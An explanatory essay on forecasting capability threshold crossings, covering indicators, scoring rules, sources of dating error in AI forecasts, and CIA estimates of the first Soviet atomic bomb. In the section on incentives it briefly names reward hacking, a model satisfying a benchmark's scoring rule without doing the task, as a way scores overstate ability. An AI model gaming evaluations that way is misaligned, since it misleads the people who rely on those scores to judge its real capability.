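# Forecasting when a capability threshold will be crossed: early indicators and the record of expert error

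## What it means to forecast a threshold crossing, and how the forecast is scored

A capability forecast is an estimate of when a state, a technology or a machine will first be able to do a specified task. Intelligence services have made such forecasts about foreign weapons programmes since the 1940s. Research groups, prediction platforms and AI companies now make them about artificial intelligence. The date matters to governments writing safety rules and to developers deciding which safeguards a model needs.

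A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that someone or something either has or has not reached. One example is testing a nuclear device, which the Soviet Union first did in August 1949. Another is winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, which AI researchers adopted as a target for their systems. The crossing is the first time a state or system reaches the threshold, and the forecaster tries to predict its date. An indicator is anything observable before the crossing that the forecaster uses to infer that date.

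A threshold is only usable if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has been crossed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, does poorly by this standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human team checked, lists eight definitions, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Prediction platforms have to settle their questions, so they choose narrower criteria that are easier to check. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this alone makes the platforms' predicted dates earlier, because narrower criteria are easier to meet.

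### Kinds of indicator

For someone learning to drive a manual car, the threshold might be passing the road test. The number of lessons she has taken is an input indicator, which measures resources. Lessons are easy to count, but after forty of them one pupil may be ready while another still stalls at junctions. Her record of driving on quiet streets without the instructor touching the brake is a partial-performance indicator, because it measures success at an easier version of the task. Clutch control is a precursor, a component that the full ability requires, but many learners who have it still fail the test.

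For AI, the usual input indicator is training compute, the total calculation used to build a model. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific date predictions as a weak one. By robust they mean consistent and independent, and they state that the ratings do not measure accuracy about dates. Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. Sarma and colleagues are also wary of regulatory thresholds based on compute. Such thresholds are comparatively easy to administer, but the same compute can produce models of different ability, developers can game the limit, and the key figures are often proprietary.

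### From an indicator to a date

Getting a date out of an indicator takes four steps. The forecaster chooses the indicator, estimates how fast it is changing, states the level that corresponds to the threshold, and solves for the time at which the indicator gets there. If the indicator stands at $x_0$ today, multiplies by a factor $g$ every year and has to reach a level $L$, the wait in years is

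$$T = \frac{\ln(L/x_0)}{\ln g}.$$

An indicator that stands at 10, doubles every year and has to reach 80 gets there in three years.

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which she wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, combines an indicator, a rate and a level in this way. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the indicator is available computing power, the rate comes from trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, and the level is an anchor point, typically an estimate of the human brain's computational capacity. Its median date for the crossing was around 2050. Later analyses that put newer trend data into models of this type got central estimates around 2030.

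Each step rests on an assumption. The indicator has to track the ability, and keep tracking it once people try to raise their scores. A learner who practises only the local test route will seem a better driver than she is, and AI developers are similarly tempted to train for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rate of improvement also has to hold until the threshold is crossed. Extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues note, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

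The level $L$ is usually the most uncertain number. Nobody has observed a machine crossing the AGI threshold and measured the compute it took, so Cotra had to assume that brain-equivalent compute would be enough. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological inputs can move the forecast by decades. The last step calculates the date from the earlier estimates by simple arithmetic, so the date has all their uncertainty, and a single year is a poor way to report it.

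The formula also leaves out the difference between being able to do something and deciding to do it, and some thresholds require both. The learner may be good enough to pass in March but not book her test until July. A government that can build a nuclear bomb still has to order a test, and it may have reasons to wait or never to test. Its uranium and reactors are much stronger evidence of its ability than of its intent. A forecast can therefore be right about the ability and wrong about the date, so anyone scoring it first needs to know which of the two the forecaster claimed.

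With AI, the corresponding gap is between a capability existing inside a company, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effect on society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Not all of that 69-year difference reflects expected delays in adoption, because the two questions differ in other ways too, and survey answers in this field shift a good deal with the wording of the question.

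### The forms a forecast takes, and the Brier score

Forecasters state their beliefs about a crossing in two main ways. One is a probability by a deadline, such as a 20% chance that some AI system passes a named test before the end of 2028. The other is a median date with quantiles. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the crossing a 50% chance of having happened, and the quantiles give dates for other probabilities, such as 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2055. Both formats describe points on the same cumulative probability curve, so someone who has the whole curve can convert between them. The median alone leaves out most of the curve, so two forecasters with a median of 2035 can give very different probabilities for a crossing by 2028. A forecaster who thinks the crossing will probably never happen has no median date.

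The standard score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down anything other than what they believed. In its common modern form, for $n$ yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double. Readers comparing scores across papers have to check which version they are looking at.

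Under this rule, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but states $q$. The expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. Brier described a forecaster as "fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

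A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Brier gives ten actual rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time, as past climate records might suggest, scores 0.44. The gap between 0.19 and 0.42 measures the real forecaster's skill at telling wet periods from dry ones.

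The score for threshold-crossing forecasts is informative only over many questions. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the crossing happens and 0.04 if it does not, and neither score shows whether 20% was a sensible forecast. The same is true of forecast dates. Over a large set of forecasts, about half the crossings should fall before the stated medians and about four-fifths between the 10% and 90% dates, but a single crossing can fall on almost any date without showing that a forecast was wrong. No forecasts of AGI have been resolved. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy on long, vague ones.

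### Scoring an indicator

An indicator needs a different test, in which someone fixes an alarm level in advance and then counts how often the event followed when the indicator reached that level and when it did not. Weather services have the oldest routine for this, and WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* illustrates it with an invented year of daily rain forecasts.

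| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The forecasts were right on 83% of days, but a forecaster who said "no rain" every day would have been right on 71%. When an event is rare, a skilled forecaster and one who always says "no" get nearly the same score on this measure. The hit rate, the share of rainy days that had a warning, is 82 out of 105, or 78%.

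Two measures of false alarms have confusingly similar names. The false-alarm rate is the share of dry days that had a warning, 38 out of 260, or 15%. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by rain, 38 out of 120, or 32%. A person who has just received a warning cares about the ratio, which depends heavily on how often it rains.

A threshold crossing happens once per case, so the timing of the alarm matters as well. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small language models, allows each training run at most one alarm. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the crossing. An alarm after the crossing gets no credit, and a crossing without an alarm counts as a miss. Howe counts false alarms only over runs in which the ability never arrives. He also insists on an absolute definition of the crossing, because his first definition,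 half of each run's own best score, was thrown off by a single anomalous reading late in training.

A lower alarm level catches more crossings, and usually catches them earlier, but it also produces more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible alarm level, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A claim that an indicator "caught nine crossings out of ten" gives the hit rate at one alarm level but omits the false-alarm rate.

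Scoring an indicator also requires cases in which the capability never arrived, which historians and analysts tend not to collect. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how omitting such cases can mislead researchers. Ecologists look for signs that a population is approaching collapse, such as growing swings in its size and a growing resemblance between each reading and the last. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with no drift towards collapse, and picked out 266 runs that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed a markedly stronger upward trend in the warning signs than otherwise identical runs that had not collapsed. A researcher who studied only the collapses would have concluded that the indicator had detected a drift that did not exist. The prosecutor in the title makes the same kind of error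 when he concludes that the defendant is unlikely to be innocent because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent, although the two probabilities can differ greatly.

Some false alarms are systematic. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs but never undergo the transition. Howe deliberately built such a case, using a component that forms in language models before they acquire a certain copying ability. He trained models that could not acquire the ability. In the first ten runs the component never formed, so it looked like a flawless precursor. He then changed the training language so that the component was useful for something else. It formed in all ten of the new runs, although the models still could not acquire the ability, so every run produced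 a false alarm.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, looked for the same statistical warning signs in temperature records from honeybee hives. Their models of colony collapse predicted these signs, and the records did contain such trends, but the trends barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

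A weapons programme that has not tested by 2030 may test in 2031, and a training run that ended without the ability might have gained it with a larger budget, so neither clearly shows that the crossing would never have happened. Howe distinguishes runs that merely ran out of budget from runs in which the ability could not form. Analysts often can't make that distinction for historical cases, so they have to state a period in advance and count an alarm as false if no crossing follows within it.

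### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that, before any alarm, a forecaster gives a crossing within five years a 20% chance. The indicator has a good record: it gave an alarm before 90% of past crossings, and in only 30% of the cases where no crossing came. Now it gives an alarm. In 100 such cases, 20 would lead to a crossing, and 18 of those would have an alarm. The other 80 would not, and 24 of those would have an alarm as well. That makes 42 alarms, of which 18 are genuine, so the chance of a crossing has risen from 20% to 43%. In symbols, with $C$ for a crossing and $A$ for an alarm, this is Bayes' theorem:

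$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43.$$

So even after an alarm from an indicator that catches nine crossings in ten, a crossing can still be less likely than not. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence here. Only 2 of the 58 cases without an alarm lead to a crossing, which lowers the chance to about 3%.

An indicator that caught every crossing would raise the chance of a crossing after an alarm only from 43% to 45%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% would raise it to 82%, which is why the missing negative cases matter so much. If a second indicator with the same record also gave an alarm, the chance would rise from 43% to 69%, but only if the two err independently, which indicators tracking spending on the same programme do not.

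Whether 43% is enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which no score includes. If being caught unprepared would be more than about one and a third times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, preparing is the better choice at those odds. The WMO notes that missing fog at an airport is so expensive that deliberate over-warning may be justified, though squared-error scores such as Brier's will penalize it heavily.

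## Why a steady indicator can give the wrong date

A forecaster can have years of steady readings and still be far out on the date. The arithmetic is simplest for an indicator that rises by the same amount every year. If it stands at $x_0$ at time $t_0$, gains $r$ a year and has to reach $L$, the crossing date is

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{L - x_0}{r}.$$

Suppose an indicator stands at 40 points in 2030, gains 10 points a year and has to reach 100. Dividing the remaining 60 points by 10 gives six years, so the forecast crossing is in 2036. The earlier formula for an indicator that multiplies every year is the same calculation done in logarithms. A forecast is too early if its date falls before the real crossing, and too late if it falls after.

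Small errors in the required level and in the rate move the date by roughly

$$\Delta t^* \approx \frac{\Delta L}{r} - \frac{L - x_0}{r}\cdot\frac{\Delta r}{r}.$$

An error in the threshold's level shifts the forecast date by the same number of years however far off the crossing is. If the threshold is really at 120 points, the crossing comes two years later than forecast, in 2038. An error in the rate shifts the date more the longer the wait. A 20% error moves it by a little over a year on a six-year wait and by about six years on a thirty-year one.

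If an indicator doubles at regular intervals, a tenfold error in the required level shifts the forecast date by 3.3 doubling times. That is under two years if the indicator doubles every six months and almost seven if it doubles every two years. So disagreement about the brain's computing power matters less to a forecast date when compute is growing fast.

Overestimating the indicator's growth rate also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the indicator actually gains 20 points a year, the crossing comes after three years instead of six, but if it gains 5, the crossing takes twelve. Forecasters with several scenarios often average the paths and read the date off the average, which hides this asymmetry. The average of those two paths gains 12.5 points a year and crosses after 4.8 years, while the two waits average 7.5 years. *On a new approach for estimating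 threshold crossing times* (de la Peña, 2011) compared the average-path method with alternatives on climate projections and found that the alternatives did better in several situations.

Real indicators wobble as well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of 53 technologies and split the error of a forecast made $\tau$ years ahead into two parts:

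$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_i.$$

$\mu$ is the true yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, $\hat{\mu}$ is the forecaster's estimate of it, and each $n_i$ is one year's random shock. If the estimate rests on $m$ past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead grows in proportion to $\tau + \tau^2/m$, where the first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, error in the rate matters more. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of past data, each using six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, although the simplest version understated the squared errors by about half until they let part of one year's shock carry over into the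 next.

Their solar example shows how wide the resulting range of dates can be. Solar module prices had been falling by about 10% a year up to 2013. If a rival's price stayed at a third of solar's 2013 price, solar would undercut it in 2024 based on the trend alone. With the error formula included, solar has a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11, and 90% only after about 32. The range extends more than three times as far after the 50% date as before it.

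### Twenty steps that all have to work

Crossing many thresholds requires every step in a sequence to succeed. If a task has $N$ steps that each succeed independently with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of success is $p^N$. With 20 steps, a per-step reliability of 0.90 gives 12%, 0.97 gives 54% and 0.99 gives 82%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ on the chance of success, where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate per step. Here $\varepsilon N$ is the expected number of failures in one attempt, which for 20 steps is 2 at 90% reliability and 0.2 at 99%.

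Now let the failure rate halve every year, which is as smooth as progress gets.

| Year | Per-step failure rate | Per-step reliability | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

In year 1, a forecaster who draws a straight line through the last column expects a 50% success rate in more than forty years. It arrives in two and a half. A forecaster who watches per-step reliability sees the yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5, and may conclude that progress is stalling just as whole-task success takes off. Both forecasts are too late. The opposite mistake is to see 90% per-step reliability in year 2 and call the task nearly solved, when seven attempts in eight still fail. (Part of the dispute over sudden new abilities in language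 models is about which kind of score researchers plotted.)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a system completes at a given success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a task fails at the first wrong step and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 97% reliability per step, that length rises to about 23 steps, and at 99% to about 69. Shrinking gains on short tests are therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a system can complete, which is one interpretation of METR's time-horizon trend for AI models.

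The derivation assumes that steps fail independently, that their reliability stays constant and that the system never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asking for a running total, one word per turn. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on, and it dropped further when the experimenters planted wrong answers in the earlier turns. For models like these, a forecast that assumes accuracy on a short test will hold over a longer task gives a date that is too early.

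The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Where to Look* (2026) reports on a model trained to move through a scene towards a target viewpoint. The model matched the expert's move on 72.1% of single steps and succeeded in 9.4% of whole episodes, which took roughly 30 decisions each. Compounding errors account for most of that gap, but if errors were independent and every one were fatal, the success rate would have been below 0.01%. Presumably many moves that differ from the expert's do no lasting harm.

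Greater length does not lower accuracy on every task. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps of a procedure into the exact reference order 86.8% of the time when there were two steps and 33.1% when there were nine or more. When the task was to spot an incorrect step, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 68.5% at four steps to 80.3% at nine or more. So $p^N$ explains why a pass can come suddenly, but it is a poor substitute for testing on full-length tasks.

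### Parts that all have to exist

A capability may also need several separate components before anyone can attempt it. A long-range missile needs an engine, a guidance system and a heat shield. If each has a 50% chance of being ready by a given year, and the three projects are independent, the chance that all three are ready is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one is ready is 87.5%, which is also the chance that an indicator following the fastest component will have given an alarm by then. That alarm will usually be premature.

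Suppose a capability needs three components, and each one's completion date follows a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years. The median date is then about 2036 for the first component completed and about 2044 for the last. A forecaster who took the first date as the date for the whole capability would be about eight years too early, and one who averaged the three dates would be about four years too early.

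The 12.5% figure assumes that the three components arrive independently. If one cause, such as a single budget decision, delivers all three together, the chance that they are all ready is 50%, so the actual chance is usually between 12.5% and 50%. The list of components may also be wrong. If engineers find a design that doesn't need one of them, a forecaster who was waiting for that component will predict too late a date.

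### When the rate changes

The indicator in the earlier example stands at 40 in 2030 and should reach 100 in 2036. If a new method doubles its yearly gain in 2032, the crossing comes in 2034. If an obstacle halves the gain that year instead, it comes in 2040. If growth levels off at 95, the crossing never comes. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024), a mathematical study of growth curves, assigns an infinite crossing time to any boundary above the ceiling. A curve that will level off looks much like one that won't while it is still far below its ceiling, so early data give little warning.

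Reasoning models are a recent example of how a new method can make a forecast wrong. When Sinha and colleagues ran their running-total task without letting models write out any reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. The related model R1, which reasons before it answers, managed more than 100. A trend fitted only to models that answer directly would have predicted a much later date for reaching that level. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) explains more generally that results from small models cannot be extrapolated across a structural break in the curve, because the function that fits small models doesn't apply to large ones.

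Climate scientists face the same problem with tipping points, where a slow change abruptly pushes a system such as an ocean current into another state. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) measure how fast a simulated system recovers from small disturbances. They fit a straight line to the square of that recovery rate and solve for the date when the line reaches zero, which is the crossing formula applied to a falling indicator. They warn that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the trend will continue to the tipping point.

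In their simulations, the extrapolation fails if the outside pressure on the system reverses, or if the system is still too far from tipping for the straight line to apply. It also fails if a different part of the system becomes the least stable, and *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) notes that the trend can then change quite abruptly. When a slow system tips, it can also make a faster system that depends on it tip. Warnings for the faster system then typically appear only while the slow one is already tipping, which leaves far less lead time than the long build-up suggests.

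Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that extrapolating historical data cannot reliably date a tipping point, even assuming one is approaching. Farmer and Lafond also saw clear breaks in their cost data, but concluded that these were too small and too rare to prevent forecasting. The two positions are compatible because Farmer and Lafond forecast a range of prices and could check their forecasts against dozens of technologies, whereas the Atlantic's overturning circulation is a single system with no collapse in the instrumental record to check against.

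An indicator can start rising faster because its test changed, even if the pace of progress did not. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven AI models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). An analyst who joins the two series without correcting for this will mistake the change of test for faster progress.

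### When people have a stake in the indicator

People who gain from a high score will try to raise the score itself. Suppose that half of the invented indicator's 10 points a year come from real ability and half from practice on the test. The score reaches 100 in 2036 as predicted, but ability is only at 70 then and doesn't reach 100 until 2042. This effect, which economists call Goodhart's law, makes forecasts too early. Costa's benchmark histories include two AI versions of it: contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, and reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. A forecaster would need to know how many points each adds.

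Incentives can also push an indicator down. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme, or a company that would face restrictions above a certain score, gains from a low reading, and forecasts based on that reading will give too late a date. Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to read low even when everyone is honest, because a test can fail to bring out an ability that a model has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a tester who can never detect more danger than exists, and who therefore notices a crossing either late or not at all. In this model, changing the sensitivity of the tests affects the chance of missing the crossing entirely much more than it affects the average delay.

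### Five indicators that amount to one

A forecaster with five indicators pointing to the same year will feel surer than a forecaster with one. If each indicator's date has a typical error of $\sigma$ and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ dates has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If five indicators are each typically wrong by four years, their average is typically wrong by 1.8 years when their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 3.7 years, so the four extra indicators add almost no accuracy.

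Correlated forecast errors are common. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts a technology's cost from the passage of time, while Wright's law predicts it from how much producers have made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so they provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

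Costa collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress and found that 52 came from a single METR programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 findings were equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. He assembled the sample himself, so the figure describes his collection and not the whole field, but the 52 results share tasks and scoring methods and shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. Correlation makes a forecast's stated range too narrow and makes forecasts miss together, though it doesn't push them in either direction.

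### What each mechanism predicts, and how to test it

The mechanisms would leave different traces in a record of past forecasts.

| Source of error | Forecast is | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate | too early or too late | misses grow with the length of the wait |
| Wrong required level | too early or too late | the indicator follows its trend, but the crossing comes at a different level |
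| Many steps, forecaster extrapolates whole-task success | too late | scores near zero shortly before the crossing |
| Many steps, forecaster relies on short tests | too early | high scores on short tasks, failure on long ones |
| Several components, forecaster tracks the fastest | too early | a long wait after the alarm with one part missing |
| New method | too late | the trend steepens before the crossing |
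| Obstacle or ceiling | too early | the trend flattens below the threshold |
| People work to raise the indicator | too early | the score reaches its level, but the ability fails elsewhere |
| People conceal the ability | too late | low readings up to the crossing |
| Correlated indicators | too early or too late | many forecasts miss in the same direction |

We can't tell from a list of famous failures which of these errors are common, because people remember surprises and forget forecasts that came true. Suppose analysts make 1,000 forecasts and 100 fail, and historians later write about half of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes. Their books will cover 50 failures and 18 successes, so the failure rate will appear to be 74% when it was really 10%. If the real rate were 30%, it would appear to be 91%. To estimate the real rate from the books, we would need to know how likely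 historians were to write about a failure and about a success.

Selection can also distort the apparent balance between early and late errors. Forecasts that were too late probably get more attention than forecasts that were too early, because a crossing that surprises everyone happens on a particular date and makes the news, but there is no event to report when a predicted crossing doesn't happen.

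Boettiger and Hastings found that simulated populations showed warning signs before collapses that happened by chance. They recommend replicated experiments, because the researcher then has every run and not only the memorable ones. Historical events cannot be replicated, so the nearest substitute is to collect every forecast that meets a rule fixed in advance. Even careful researchers find that hard. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

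## Intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes and satellites

Declassified intelligence estimates are useful for studying how forecasts go wrong because each is dated, most set out the evidence behind the judgement, and nobody could quietly revise them once the outcome was known. The four cases here are all famous, so they can't show how often such estimates fail, but the documents are detailed enough to trace which steps in the reasoning from indicator to predicted date proved sound.

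### The first Soviet bomb, 1949

In the late 1940s the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical branch, had to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts from 1946 to just before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) edited related documents for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, and points to another forecast ORE issued after the test.

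| Date of forecast | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950, as a worst case | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | none given | mid-1953 |

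The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American weather plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific, triggering the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. On 9 September, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019). On 20 September, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to its analysts having lost touch with the agency's scientific intelligence work.

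The analysts who followed the Soviet bomb were physicists and engineers, many of them from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. They had expected to track Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet security prevented this, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts turned instead to input indicators, especially uranium ore.

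Intelligence analysts thought they could measure the Soviet supply of uranium ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich deposits outside Soviet territory, and Soviet ore was poor, often only 1–2% uranium. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They concluded that it had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942.

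The analysts used the American timetable to estimate how soon the Soviet Union could have a bomb. The United States had taken 31 months to go from its first reactor to its first explosion, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947, the date they used for the first Soviet reactor, gave January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

Steury considers American experience a poor guide to the Soviet programme because it left out what the Soviets gained from spies, German scientists, published American reports and the certainty that a bomb was possible. But the American timetable proved fairly accurate. The Soviet Union started its first experimental reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The worst case in the June 1947 estimate was four months too late, closer than any date ORE gave in the next two years. By Steury's account, the belief that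 commercial isolation would slow the Soviet programme probably pushed the forecast out to 1953.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

ORE had evidence against its estimate of the Soviet uranium ore supply. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury states that such a quantity could only have been for nuclear use. Each month's shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate the 514 tons of oxide would have run out in about seven months.

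The analysts kept their ore figure and took this mismatch as a reason to doubt the programme. In their June 1947 report they concluded that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but because the known ore could not support a project of that size, they judged that the programme was going badly. Stronger evidence soon followed. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of calcium leaving in July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were producing uranium, and CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable. ORE still did not move its forecast to an earlier date.

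Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people with scientific training trusted survey data over reports from secret sources. The analysts also mistook the prewar surveys' figure for Soviet uranium for a maximum. It was a minimum, because the surveys covered only the deposits that geologists had already found. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the CIA had no direct evidence of.

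In the summer of 1948, Hillenkoetter told Truman in a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. He therefore raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. He kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If a shortage of uranium was the reason for expecting a late bomb, the higher estimate of reserves should have made that date earlier.

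The same memorandum shows that confidence can grow without new evidence. In December 1947 ORE wrote that it could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later Hillenkoetter told Truman that the probable date was mid-1953, but also that nothing received since December required a change in the argument.

### Heavy water, graphite and spies

The CIA was also watching for the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a moderator to slow neutrons, and the practical choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a cover note to the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, that the agencies now had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium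 for a bomb before mid-1951. The agencies had not heard even a rumour of suitable graphite, but Arneson would not rule out a graphite reactor.

The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* adds that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The mid-1951 date therefore depended on a component that the first bomb did not need.

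Arneson's note also mentions an indicator from much later in the process: the agencies had evidence of a finished chemical plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. Arneson allowed that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. The evidence helped to keep the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 but did not change the most probable date, and the Soviets exploded a bomb eight weeks later.

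Espionage, the usual explanation for the surprise, accounts for at most about half of ORE's error. ORE did misjudge how much it helped. As late as July 1950, the CIA believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before ORE's most probable date.

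Agreement between agencies did little to prevent error. The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission all concurred in the 1948 forecast. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also predicted too late a date for the Soviet bomb, and it too relied mainly on the shortage of uranium. By 1949 the two countries were working out the Soviet ore figures together. The agencies' errors were shared, and five indicators with shared errors are worth little more than one.

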